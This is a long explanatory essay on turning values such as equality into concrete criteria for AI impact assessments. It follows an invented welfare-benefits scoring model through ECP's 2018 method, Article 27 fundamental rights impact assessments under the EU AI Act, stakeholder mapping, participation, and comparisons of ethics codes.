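# Turning societal values such as equality and freedom into criteria for assessing AI deployments

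## What it means to assess an AI system against a value

An impact assessment of an AI system systematically examines how the system will affect people and whether those effects are justified. The organisation that wants to use the system, its deployer, normally carries out the assessment before the system goes into service, while design changes are still cheap. Some assessments keep to one body of rules. A data protection assessment, for instance, deals mainly with the handling of personal data. Others start from a set of values, such as equality, freedom and dignity, and require the deployer to show that the system respects them.

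Almost everyone agrees that an AI system should respect equality, but nobody can check a system against "equality" as it stands. An invented case, the benefits example, illustrates the problem. A city pays a welfare benefit and receives 10,000 applications for it a year. A model scores every application and flags 900 of them, or 9 percent, for investigation. Flagged applicants wait six weeks longer for payment than the others, which adds up to 5,400 weeks of extra waiting a year.

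Suppose the city council asks two officials to check whether this system respects equality. One finds neither nationality nor sex among the input fields and reports no problem. The other compares neighbourhoods, finds that the model flags applicants from some of them far more often, and reports a problem. Both have their facts right and both value equality, but they checked different things, and the word "equality" does not specify which is the right thing to check.

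### From a value to an observable

Turning the word into something the two officials could settle between them takes several steps, and it helps to give each step's result its own name.

| Term | Meaning | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | An ideal that a society or the people in it strive for | Equality |
| Principle | A general statement of what a value requires | "The city treats equal applications equally" |
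| Interest | Something in which a person has a stake, so that a setback to it leaves the person worse off | Having the money in time to pay the rent |
| Harm | A setback to an interest | Six more weeks without the money |
| Fundamental right | An entitlement that a constitution, charter or treaty gives to persons | The right to non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights |
| Criterion | A statement of what would count as fulfilling or violating a value in a given use | "Among applicants whose papers are in order, the model flags no nationality more often than another" |
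| Indicator | A question or quantity that shows whether the deployment meets a criterion | The share of correct applications that the model flags, per nationality |
| Observable | The recorded answer or measured number that an indicator takes | The percentages in last year's records |

An assessment should distinguish harms from violations of rights. If an investigator holds up a payment for an excellent reason, the applicant still goes without money for six weeks. That harms the applicant but may not violate anyone's rights, and whether the city can justify it is a separate question. Legal writing makes this distinction less strictly. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, observe that "risk to", "impact on" and "harm to" fundamental rights all refer to similar things.

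Someone has to commit to a criterion. Once the city has decided to compare applicants whose papers are in order by nationality, the remaining work is mostly counting. More data would not have helped the two officials before that decision, because they disagreed about what the data had to show.

### A Dutch method from 2018

ECP's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* (2018) was an early attempt to lead organisations from values to questions. ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society, convened a group of lawyers, computer scientists and people from companies and government to write it. It builds on a 2006 guide to the legal side of autonomous systems and adds the ethical side. Its use is voluntary. It is meant mainly for the deployer, which ECP calls the "user", because the group held that the deployer, not the supplier, should set the ethical limits. In ECP's terms, the applicant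 in the benefits example is an "individual" or "end user", even if she never touches the system.

The method has eight steps:

1. **Screening.** The organisation answers questions such as whether the AI enters a new social domain, uses sensitive personal data or makes decisions with serious consequences for people. One "yes" makes an assessment a good idea, and several make it highly recommended.
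2. **Description** of the goal, the technology, the data and the actors.
3. **Benefits** for the organisation, for individuals and for society.
4. **Justification.** Are the goal, and the way of reaching it, ethically and legally defensible?
5. **Reliability, safety and transparency,** and the measures that secure them.
6. **Weighing.** Is the impact in proportion to the goal, is there a less drastic way to reach it, and which remaining risks are acceptable?
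7. **Documentation,** so that the organisation can account for its choices.
8. **Review,** periodically and whenever the purpose, the data sources or the system's room for decision changes.

The city would finish the screening quickly, since its model affects people's income. The description takes more thought. ECP wants the goal made explicit and, as far as possible, quantified, together with the constraints on the system and a tolerable margin of error. Its example is a self-driving car, which will disregard other road users if its only goal is to arrive quickly, and will never leave if its only goal is to keep the road safe. The city has the same problem. If the only goal is that nobody should wait, the best model flags nobody, but a model designed only to catch irregular applications takes no account of the six-week wait.

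Reliability, safety and transparency are necessary in this scheme but not sufficient. A model could find exactly the applications the city built it to find, run on secure servers and have a published explanation, even though the city built it to find the wrong applications.

That is a matter for the fourth step, where the values come in. It consists of three questions:

- Which actors take part in the application or feel its effects?
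- Do laws and regulations already contain the values and interests at stake?
- Which values and interests play a role in this particular deployment?

The order is a little odd, because the question about the law presupposes a list of values that the assessor only draws up in answering the next question. In practice, the assessor would go back and forth between the two. The law comes early because a society has already turned part of its values into rules. ECP therefore starts from existing law and turns to the values themselves where the law is unclear or incomplete. For the city, equality law will cover much of the question of nationality, but it may not settle whether six weeks is too long for someone without savings.

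The method's central proposal, also part of this step, is that the assessor should translate values into interests. ECP argues that it is hard to judge a deployment directly against values because they are abstract, but that acting against a value generally harms somebody's interests, directly or indirectly. A breach of equality, for example, can be discrimination against a person or a group. The question "does the system respect equality?" then becomes something like "whose money comes later, and is there a good reason for that?" ECP emphasizes the interests of individuals, which in its view largely match fundamental rights, both classic ones such as privacy and social ones such as education.

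To help with the translation, a code of conduct in the annex provides sample questions for most of the values it covers. One question under autonomy is whether the individual can influence the AI's decision at any point, and one under fairness is whether the use favours or disadvantages specific groups. The city could answer both, but many of the other questions begin with "to what extent" and have no failing answer. The method takes an organisation from a value to an interest and then to a question, but it doesn't provide a criterion for judging the answer.

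This is at least partly deliberate. ECP leaves organisations to decide what they consider ethical, within the law and in line with the views of society, because it does not want to lay down what is allowed. The drawback is that two cities with the same model and the same facts could both follow the method correctly and fill in the same form, yet one could go ahead while the other stops.

### Principles without practices

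By 2019 more than 20 firms had published frameworks, principles or policies for AI, often with little guidance attached. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the complaint that these documents gave people very little help in their work. Google had the principle "Be socially beneficial", and the Finnish firm Futurice promised to avoid creating or reinforcing bias. An engineer who reads either sentence still does not know what to do differently. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that one can rarely deduce requirements from principles, since so much depends on the technology, the context of use and local norms. Other critics suspected that firms used their principles to look responsible while escaping real accountability.

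Schiff and colleagues grant that this may be true of some firms but prefer a more charitable account. They argue that the effects of AI are broad and interconnected, that responsibility for them is divided among many people, and that organisations' habits and norms get in the way. There are also too many tools (a 2019 review by Morley and colleagues counted 106) and too little guidance on using them. Their point about the divide between disciplines fits the benefits example best. A conscientious engineer picks one plausible measure of fairness, applies it and reports it openly, but this leaves most of social scientists' concerns about fairness unaddressed. A social scientist or ethicist may do justice to the whole concept without giving the engineer anything to compute.

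They propose impact assessment as the remedy, provided that it is broad, flexible and participatory, is repeated over time, and comes with enough guidance to carry out. They support this with argument and one worked case, on the use of AI in restoring forests. This makes the proposal reasonable, but it does not show that assessments change what organisations do.

Five years later, *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas still do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. It also found that awareness of the different rights remains low. According to FRA's announcement, researchers interviewed AI experts, providers and deployers in Germany, Ireland and other countries for the report.

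### The duty in Article 27

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will soon require some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. A FRIA is an impact assessment that uses a catalogue of fundamental rights as its list of values. *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes it as a check on which rights a system might affect, who could be harmed, and what would prevent or reduce that harm. The idea is older than the Act, and *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) traces it back to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

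The first paragraph of Article 27 lists six elements. For the benefits example they would come out roughly like this:

- **(a) The process in which the deployer will use the system.** Applications arrive, the model scores them, an investigator takes the flagged ones, and payment waits.
- **(b) The period and frequency of use.** Throughout the year, on all 10,000 applications.
- **(c) The categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect.** Applicants, and at the very least also those who live on their income.
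- **(d) The specific risks of harm to them.** Six weeks without money, the strain of being under suspicion, and possibly flags that land more heavily on one group than on another.
- **(e) Human oversight.** How an investigator can overrule a flag, following the supplier's instructions for use.
- **(f) What happens if the risks materialise,** including internal governance and complaints. The city might offer an emergency payment and a desk for objections.

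Under (d) the deployer has to turn rights into harms, much as ECP had proposed for values. Deployers need the most help with this step, because the article gives no method for finding the harms and sets no level at which a harm becomes too serious. None of the six elements is like the weighing in the Dutch method either. The city could truthfully report that most of the people it flags are of one nationality, describe its desk for objections, and complete the list without explaining why the system is worth having. Equality law would still apply, but as a protection outside the assessment.

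The duty applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, when they deploy a system for one of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk in life and health insurance. The city is a public body, and Annex III includes systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for public assistance benefits. The cautious reading is that the city needs a FRIA, because the model's flags delay payment and trigger an inquiry into eligibility. One could still argue that a model which only picks files for a closer look doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility.

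After completing the assessment, the deployer notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results, and it must update the information when any of the six elements changes. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. If a data protection assessment already covers some of the required information, the deployer may refer to it or copy the relevant parts. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises the FRIA in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed form.

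When CECU wrote, the duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. It is now due to start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026. The Commission published the notice with a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft questionnaire with input from FRA, and the questions follow the structure of the six elements. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they need it, and how their duty relates to the provider's duties. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems. The final version will also be available as an online tool.

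A city that wants to begin sooner can use ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide is intended mainly for public authorities, divides the assessment into five phases and includes its own questionnaire.

Comparable instruments exist outside the AI Act. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives organisations of any kind guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems on individuals and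 societies.

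## Listing who is affected

ECP begins its ethical step by listing the actors, which is practical because every later step works from this list. For each person on it, the assessor asks which of their interests the system could set back, and how badly. A colleague who reads the form can object if the city has underestimated what six weeks without money does to a family, but nothing on the form will show that the applicant's children were left out. Article 27 also requires deployers to name the categories of affected persons before the risks.

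### Roles, and people without one

ECP's roles are a reasonable start. They cover the deploying organisation, including its policy, legal, compliance and IT staff, and the professionals who work with the system or hand tasks over to it. They also cover the company that builds or supplies the system, the end users who experience its consequences, and a wider circle of politicians, public bodies, civil society and scientists. The assessor records each actor's position and what they expect or want. In the city's case, the actors are the benefits department, its case handlers, the model's supplier, the applicants, and perhaps the council and a tenants' association.

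Listing people by role helps find those who take part in the process, but it can miss others, such as a child whose mother's payment is late. Value sensitive design, a method for building values into technology from the start, instead sorts people by their relation to the system. Direct stakeholders, such as the case handler, interact with the system or its output. Indirect stakeholders, such as the child, are affected without interacting with either. The applicant could belong to either group, depending on whether a delayed payment counts as "output". The city doesn't need to settle that question as long as it considers people other than those who operate the system.

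How much harm falls on those other people depends on the technology. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. But an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that the person harmed was nearly always the one interacting with the system. Neither proportion applies to a city's scoring model. Incident databases record single reported events, so they rarely include harms that build up slowly.

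### Following one decision

A more reliable way to fill the list is to trace one decision from the input data to the last person who notices the result. Suppose a mother of two applies and the model flags her. Asking five questions will identify most of the people involved.

| Question | In the benefits example |
|---|---|
| Whose data goes in? | The applicant, her partner and her employer, and the past applicants whose files trained the model |
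| Who acts on the output? | The case handler who investigates, and the manager who decides how many flags the team can take |
| Who bears an error? | After a wrong flag: the applicant, her children and the landlord who gets the rent late. After a missed irregularity: taxpayers, and an applicant who made an honest mistake and must later repay it |
| Who loses if the system is absent? | Taxpayers, if fewer irregular payments come to light, and applicants whom case handlers would otherwise pick on a hunch |
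| Who feels it only in aggregate? | People who stop applying, and neighbourhoods that get a reputation for fraud |

Without the fourth question, the list would include only people who are harmed, and the assessor would compare the model with having no investigations at all.

The last one finds the people who are easiest to miss. If 300 residents entitled to the benefit hear about the investigations and decide not to apply, they won't appear in the 10,000 applications. The model's statistics could even improve if it would have wrongly flagged them. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) describes a similar case from a medical service. The service's list of stakeholders included elderly people who would have benefited from it but had no internet access, and who would have been missing from a list drawn from user records.

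### Where to stop, and where to split

Followed far enough, almost any decision touches everybody. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, argue that value sensitive design's definition lets in too many people and also too few. They imagine a tool that predicts reoffending for judges. The owner of a for-profit prison earns more if the tool overpredicts, so the tool affects the owner, whose perspective the designers should then value. A legislator whom the tool could never affect would have no standing at all, even with a democratic mandate to decide on its use. (To make the case pure, they place the legislator on a distant planet.)

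Their first repair, counting only those to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation, doesn't quite work. If the city paid a firm per case to investigate flagged applications, the firm would profit from every extra flag, and its contract would still get it counted. Winning an election also doesn't show that the system has any obligation to the legislator. It seems simpler to keep two lists, one of people whose interests the system could set back and one of people with the authority to decide about it. The council belongs on the second. The firm can go on the first, because being listed there means only that somebody will consider its interest, not that the interest will carry much weight.

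Ajmani and colleagues' other fix is to prioritise marginalised groups when perspectives conflict. This is a sound way to decide whom to ask first, but assessors still need to find out how large each group's harm is. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) accounts for size directly by prioritising indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected, along with large groups that are moderately affected. In the benefits example, the children would rank high under the first criterion and taxpayers possibly under the second.

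The groups on the list are still too coarse. Suppose that 250 of the 900 flagged applicants have too little saved to cover rent during the six-week wait. The delay may put them in arrears, while for the other 650 it is a nuisance or a worry. In *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing how very large online platforms affect fundamental rights, the assessor examines each stakeholder's personal and structural resilience. For the city, personal resilience would include savings, health and command of the language, and structural resilience might include whether free legal advice is available nearby. A workable rule is to split a group whenever its members would answer "what would this do to you?" in clearly different ways. Whether the model also makes more mistakes about some groups than others is a separate question that belongs under equality.

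### Who gets a say

Officials can do all of the analysis described so far at their desks. This is quick, and value scenarios can make it less narrow. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) recommends these short imagined stories about the technology and its direct and indirect stakeholders, which can bring out unusual uses and long-term effects. But officials can't learn what applicants think by imagining it. Ajmani and colleagues likewise say that their own method cannot replace interviews.

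Another option is to consult representatives. A welfare adviser has seen hundreds of delayed payments and knows what tends to go wrong, but may know less about people who never ask for advice. ECP recommends talking to representatives of end users, civil rights organisations or customer panels at every step, to test the organisation's assumptions. It also calls these talks essential for gaining support for the results. The two aims can conflict, because the participant who is most useful for testing assumptions may be the one who withholds support.

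A panel of affected people provides first-hand detail, such as which bill goes unpaid first. The most demanding option is to share the decision with the panel, for instance by requiring its consent before deploying the model. The first three options inform the city, but only this one limits the city's power to act against the panel's wishes.

### What participation has changed

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) uses 22 public documents to compare three American cases that show this difference. In one, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls its hotline. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The outside stakeholders named in its process evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court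 judge. The families whose data the model scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents. The benefits city could easily do the same by meeting a charity and a landlords' association and recording those meetings as community input.

Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Affected people testified against it before the city council in 2020, but the council renewed the contract. Oakland went furthest. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The council can still reject the recommendation. The commission's nine volunteers also had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit contended that the city had withheld documents they asked for.

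Pandey and Saxena conclude that agencies record input that doesn't constrain them and filter out input that would, above all the demand not to deploy. Their evidence fits this, but it consists of documents, so it would miss a family who may have spoken at a meeting whose minutes nobody published. They also chose their cases to show different outcomes, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common each outcome is.

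Surveys differ on how many projects only consult people. Pandey and Saxena cite Delgado and colleagues' survey of more than 80 papers, in which most projects did only that. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects and classed just 6 as public consultation, compared with 39 as community-led and 26 as joint design. Most of the gap probably arises because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes much of what Delgado and colleagues counted. The catalogue is more informative about when people participated. They helped formulate the problem in 85 projects and helped develop the model in 9.

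None of this shows that participation produces a better list of affected people or harms. *Queering the Audits* (2026) had 16 people from one conference examine four types of AI system for harms to queer communities. All had technical backgrounds in AI, and there was no ordinary audit of the same systems for comparison, so the paper presents the work as a proof of concept. There is better evidence that the choice of participants matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that demographic groups differed systematically when judging identical AI responses. Men, for example, rated them less toxic than women did. A majority vote would have hidden these differences, so a city panel should record its disagreements instead of averaging them.

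### Cost and representativeness

The usual objection is that participation costs too much and that the people who turn up represent only themselves. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) similarly argue in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* that workshops take a lot of resources, are hard to scale, and often require representative groups that an organisation cannot assemble.

Whether a panel is worth its cost depends on the stakes. Twelve people who meet three times for two hours need 72 hours' pay, plus staff time. That expense is reasonable for a model that causes 5,400 weeks of waiting a year, but it would be hard to defend for a system that sorts the city's internal mail. If the participants aren't paid, they bear the cost themselves, and in this case they are already short of money.

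Whether a panel needs to be representative depends on its purpose. To estimate how many applicants fall into arrears, the city needs a proper sample or good records, and a panel of twelve is too small. To discover that a harm exists, the city needs only one person who has suffered it, and a representative panel is not very good at finding that person. If a harm affects 5 percent of flagged applicants, a random panel of twelve has about a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of including anyone affected, and the city would need about 45 people to raise that chance to 90 percent. It is better to recruit people who are likely to be affected, such as flagged applicants with children and no savings. The objection that a panel is unrepresentative still applies where the panel shares the decision, because its members then bind people who did not choose them.

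### Language models that suggest stakeholders

A cheaper method is to have a language model propose the stakeholders. Zhou and colleagues' tool starts with a few standard roles, such as developer, end user and regulator. It prompts the model to play each role and name others whom the system significantly affects or who have influence over it. The tool adds the new roles, merges near-duplicates and repeats the process until no new roles appear or it reaches a set limit. The simulated stakeholders then list risks and pass them on to one another. For a companion chatbot, the simulated parent raised the risk that a child would come to rely on the chatbot too much.

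This method scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than a single model's list, on a five-point scale. One weakness of the comparison is that it leaves out risks that only a model listed. Experts had rated 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners came up with in workshops, and the scores are based on the 108 of these that matched something a model had produced. A second test is closer to what a city would do. Forty young chatbot users worked in 11 teams, five starting from the practitioners' risks and six from the tool's. The teams with the tool's list found more risks, especially systemic ones.

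A chatbot's list of stakeholders can vary from run to run. Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 for the stakeholders of a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. Over 25 runs, it named on average about 7 of the 12 on their reference list, and only NASA's administration and mission operations came up every time. That model is long out of date, so the score means little now, but pooling several runs is still an easy precaution.

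Suggestions may also change how people think afterwards. In the user study of *Farsight* (2024), a tool that guides developers through identifying uses, then stakeholders, then harms, participants considered indirect stakeholders more after using it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) cautions that people who volunteer for such studies tend to care about responsible AI already, so it is unclear how the tools would affect a reluctant official.

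Using the model to speak for affected people is riskier than using it to identify them. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) reviews findings that simulated personas stereotype and flatten the groups they stand for, and the worry that they create an illusion of involvement while real stakeholders go unheard. *Justice After Identity* (2026) accepts personas as a way to identify stakeholders and anticipate objections, if the people concerned can correct them. The city can check a suggested group quite easily. If the model suggests grandparents who lend money during the wait, a case handler can ask the next ten flagged applicants whether anyone is doing that.

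## Choosing the laws and codes that name the values at stake

Once the city knows whom its model affects, it has to decide which values to check. Ready-made lists differ enough for the choice to matter. AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI*, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, includes the eleven objectives of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These objectives include fairness, privacy, maintainability and AI expertise. A city that used only these eleven would check whether its staff can maintain the model, but its form would not cover dignity or an applicant's income.

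### What each kind of source supplies

Binding law supplies the firmest part of the list. The AI4People Institute sorts uses of AI into those that the law prohibits, those that it permits under conditions and those that it does not yet regulate. The benefits model probably belongs in the second group. The institute warns that legal analysis may yield an estimate of risk instead of a yes or no, as it does for this model. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. Payment stops as soon as the model flags an application, and an investigator looks at every flagged application only afterwards. The city may think this review is enough to comply, but an applicant could argue that the delay in payment is itself an automated decision.

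The law also changes, sometimes at short notice. According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the amendment postponing the Article 27 duty entered into force only six days before the duty was due to start. The assessor should therefore record the date each law was last checked.

Lists of fundamental rights cover much more of life than a statute on AI does. Besides privacy and non-discrimination, which most lists of AI principles also include, the EU Charter covers the rights of the child (Article 24), social assistance for people without sufficient resources (Article 34) and the right to an effective remedy before a court (Article 47). All three matter to a mother whose benefit arrives six weeks late. The Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, so the city should also consult the national constitution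 and the European Convention on Human Rights.

General AI principles usually cover the accuracy of a model and an official's power to overrule it. The Charter, written in 2000 without machine learning in mind, has no article on either. But the AI principles have to fit both a benefits model and a music recommender, so they contain little about benefits.

Sector and professional codes are closer to the work. In health care, ECP points to the laws on health professions, medical treatment and medical devices, and to many guidelines and codes of conduct. The most useful code is usually that of the profession whose work the system takes over, because it contains duties that belonged to the task when a person did it. Suppose the code for the city's investigators allows them to open an investigation only for a reason they can state. Once the model picks the files, an investigator may have no reason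 to state except the score. A general principle of explainability is similar to this duty, but the city could satisfy a loose reading of that principle by publishing a description of the model, which gives no reason for suspecting a particular applicant.

The city's own code has the least authority, because the city can change it. The code can add duties but cannot excuse a breach of anyone else's rules. It is still worth including because residents can hold the city to promises it has published.

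### The ECP code of conduct

The code in the annex to the Dutch method has two parts. The first contains nine principles, which ECP took from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The group is an independent body that advises the European Commission, and it derived the principles from the EU treaties and the Charter. In ECP's version they are:

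1. **Human dignity.** AI must not violate it.
2. **Autonomy.** AI must respect people's ability to act and decide independently.
3. **Responsibility.** Research and use must accord with human rights and other universal values.
4. **Fairness, equal access and solidarity.** AI must contribute to all three.
5. **Democracy.** AI must respect the results of democratic decisions.
6. **Rule of law, accountability and liability.** AI must comply with the principles of the rule of law.
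7. **Safety, and physical and mental integrity.** This includes cybersecurity and emotional safety.
8. **Data protection and privacy.** AI must comply with the law on both.
9. **Sustainability.** AI must not harm the environment.

The sample questions on dignity cover how far automation replaces human deliberation, whether people can take over the decision, whether they have a strong incentive to follow the system, whether individuals know they are dealing with AI, and whether the system treats people as objects. The question about incentives is probably the most useful for the city. An investigator can overrule the model, but she has a reason not to. If she clears a flagged application that later proves irregular, she will have to explain herself, but nobody will ask why she kept a correct one on hold for six weeks.

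Several of the questions under democracy are about filtering information, which the benefits model does not do, but another is whether the technology enforces policy without public deliberation. Somebody chose to flag 900 applications instead of 400, and that choice determines how many residents wait six weeks. If 900 was the supplier's default setting, the city is following a policy that its council never discussed.

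The principle on the rule of law has no sample questions, so the city would have to write its own, for instance on how an applicant can object to a flag.

The second part of the code has ten rules of practice, which update ECP's guide from 2006. They require the parties to:

1. make the organisation that uses the system identifiable where necessary;
2. provide insight into how the system works and what it has done;
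3. protect the integrity of the system and its data;
4. keep information confidential;
5. ensure continuity;
6. make the system's actions testable, predictable and traceable;
7. respect intellectual property;
8. respect privacy;
9. make clear who is responsible for what along the supply chain;
10. establish before use how an audit can verify the information processing.

These rules are more concrete than the principles, but ECP did not design them to spell out the principles in full. A system could be confidential, traceable and ready for audit and still humiliate the people it scores.

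ECP also narrowed some of the principles in adapting them. Its privacy principle amounts to compliance with existing law. The European Group on Ethics had gone further and suggested considering two new rights, one to meaningful human contact and one not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". ECP reprints that passage only in its notes. The city's model could comply with data protection law but would be hard to reconcile with a right not to be profiled.

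### How the other lists compare

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is the best-known European checklist. The European Commission set up the group, which tested a first version in 2019 and interviewed fifty companies about it. According to the group's ALTAI website, the changes that followed included shortening the list, clearly separating legal obligations from recommendations, and using fewer adjectives that are open to interpretation. The list still has more than a hundred questions, grouped under seven requirements.

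The group wants organisations to assess fundamental rights before they work through ALTAI's seven requirements, and it offers sample questions on discrimination, the rights of the child, data protection, and freedom of expression and assembly. Many of ALTAI's main questions are easy to answer favourably. For example, some ask "Did you consider the impact" on privacy, and a city that considered the impact and then ignored it could truthfully answer yes.

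The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and last revised them in May 2024. The five principles on values are short and don't include questions for an assessor. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists instruments that do, including ALTAI.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) puts into practice a recommendation that the organisation's 193 member states adopted in 2021. UNESCO wrote it mainly for officials who buy AI systems, so it would suit the city if the model comes from a supplier. The officials first establish whether AI is a proportionate way to reach the goal, and they must stop if the system is for social scoring or mass surveillance. For each of the recommendation's principles, they then describe the safeguards in place and the good and bad effects they expect. They can send parts of the questionnaire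 to bidders, and UNESCO encourages governments to publish the completed assessment.

| List | Main headings | Values without a heading of their own |
|---|---|---|
| ECP, 2018 | The nine principles above | Transparency (under autonomy), security of income |
| EU Charter, binding since 2009 | Dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights, justice | Transparency of AI, human oversight, accuracy |
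| High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2020 | Human control and agency; safety and technical robustness; privacy and the handling of data; transparency; fairness, diversity and non-discrimination; the well-being of society and the environment; accountability | Dignity, democracy (under societal well-being), security of income |
| OECD principles, 2024 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | Dignity and autonomy (both under human rights), security of income |
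| UNESCO, 2023 | Safety and security; fairness, non-discrimination and diversity; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and accountability; awareness and literacy | Dignity, democracy, security of income |

Late income is the most obvious harm in the benefits example, but none of the AI lists has a heading for it. The Charter addresses it in Article 34, under solidarity. An assessor who used only the AI lists might still think of the rent, but without being prompted by the lists.

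### How far AI codes agree

AI ethics codes do not agree closely enough for their shared values to settle the choice. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, privacy in 47, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that shared a principle often disagreed about what it meant and how to put it into practice. A larger review of 200 documents by Corrêa and colleagues (2023) also found that transparency was the most common principle.

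Such counts depend heavily on the method. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld and colleagues found privacy in 35 of 36 documents (97 percent), compared with 56 percent in the earlier study. The two teams selected different documents and grouped passages differently, which probably explains most of the gap.

Counting how often AI codes mention each principle would be a poor way for the city to choose its values, even if the count were perfect. Most drafters of those codes were not thinking about welfare applicants. A city that kept only the most frequently mentioned principles would drop dignity and solidarity, both of which it needs.

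### Whether a code changes decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the effect of the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each with an ethical choice. The study detected no difference between the decisions of participants told to consider the code and those of a control group.

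That is only one experiment with imaginary choices, and studies of business codes in general have had more mixed results. Of the 79 studies Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed in 2008, about a third found codes effective and another third found no significant relationship. The evidence that a moral reminder is enough has also weakened. In a well-known 2008 experiment, students cheated less after recalling the Ten Commandments, but a replication in 19 laboratories, published in 2018, found no such effect.

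Later experience with AI teams suggests why a code may have so little effect. Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, report on assessments they led with several organisations using the list (ALTAI). Its general questions about data often failed to help teams identify specific problems. Its recommendations were equally vague, and one was to establish mechanisms to ensure fairness. The researchers had more success when they used the questions to start a discussion, then recorded each risk with the people it affects, its likelihood, its severity and a countermeasure. For a facial recognition system, one risk was that people could not avoid recognition, and the countermeasure was a separate entrance. This evidence comes from the researchers' own practice, without a comparison group, but it fits the experiment with developers. Reading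 a code seems to achieve little unless somebody also works out what it means for the particular system.

### Rights or ethics as the yardstick

Some authors would use fundamental rights to choose the values. In *Beyond Data* (2022), Mantelero argues that ethical guidelines for AI are too vague and varied to serve as a common benchmark. He would put human rights at the core of the assessment and add ethical and social values according to the local context. Karen Yeung and colleagues argued in 2019 that firms can pick the ethical norms that suit them and face no sanction for breaking those norms. Rights are backed by courts and case law, and a deployer cannot drop one because it is inconvenient.

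ECP also starts from the law, but holds that a legal use can still be unethical. For questions the law leaves open, it offers four ethical "lenses", which focus on consequences, duties, virtues, and care for particular people. In the benefits example, an official who looks at consequences might accept 900 delays if the investigations recover enough money, while one who looks at duties might reject any delay for someone whom the city has no specific reason to suspect. ECP recommends stating which lens was chosen, so that others can discuss the choice. This is sensible, but a city that has already bought the model can try all four lenses and report the one that supports using it, which shows why Yeung and colleagues worry.

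The case for rights is weaker where the rights are open-ended. Article 34 of the Charter recognises social assistance "in accordance with the rules laid down by" EU and national law, so it leaves the details to the legislature and does not settle whether six weeks is too long. Rights also fit individual claims better than effects spread over many people. The 300 residents who stay away for fear of an investigation have received no decision to challenge in court, but an ethical assessment can still count them.

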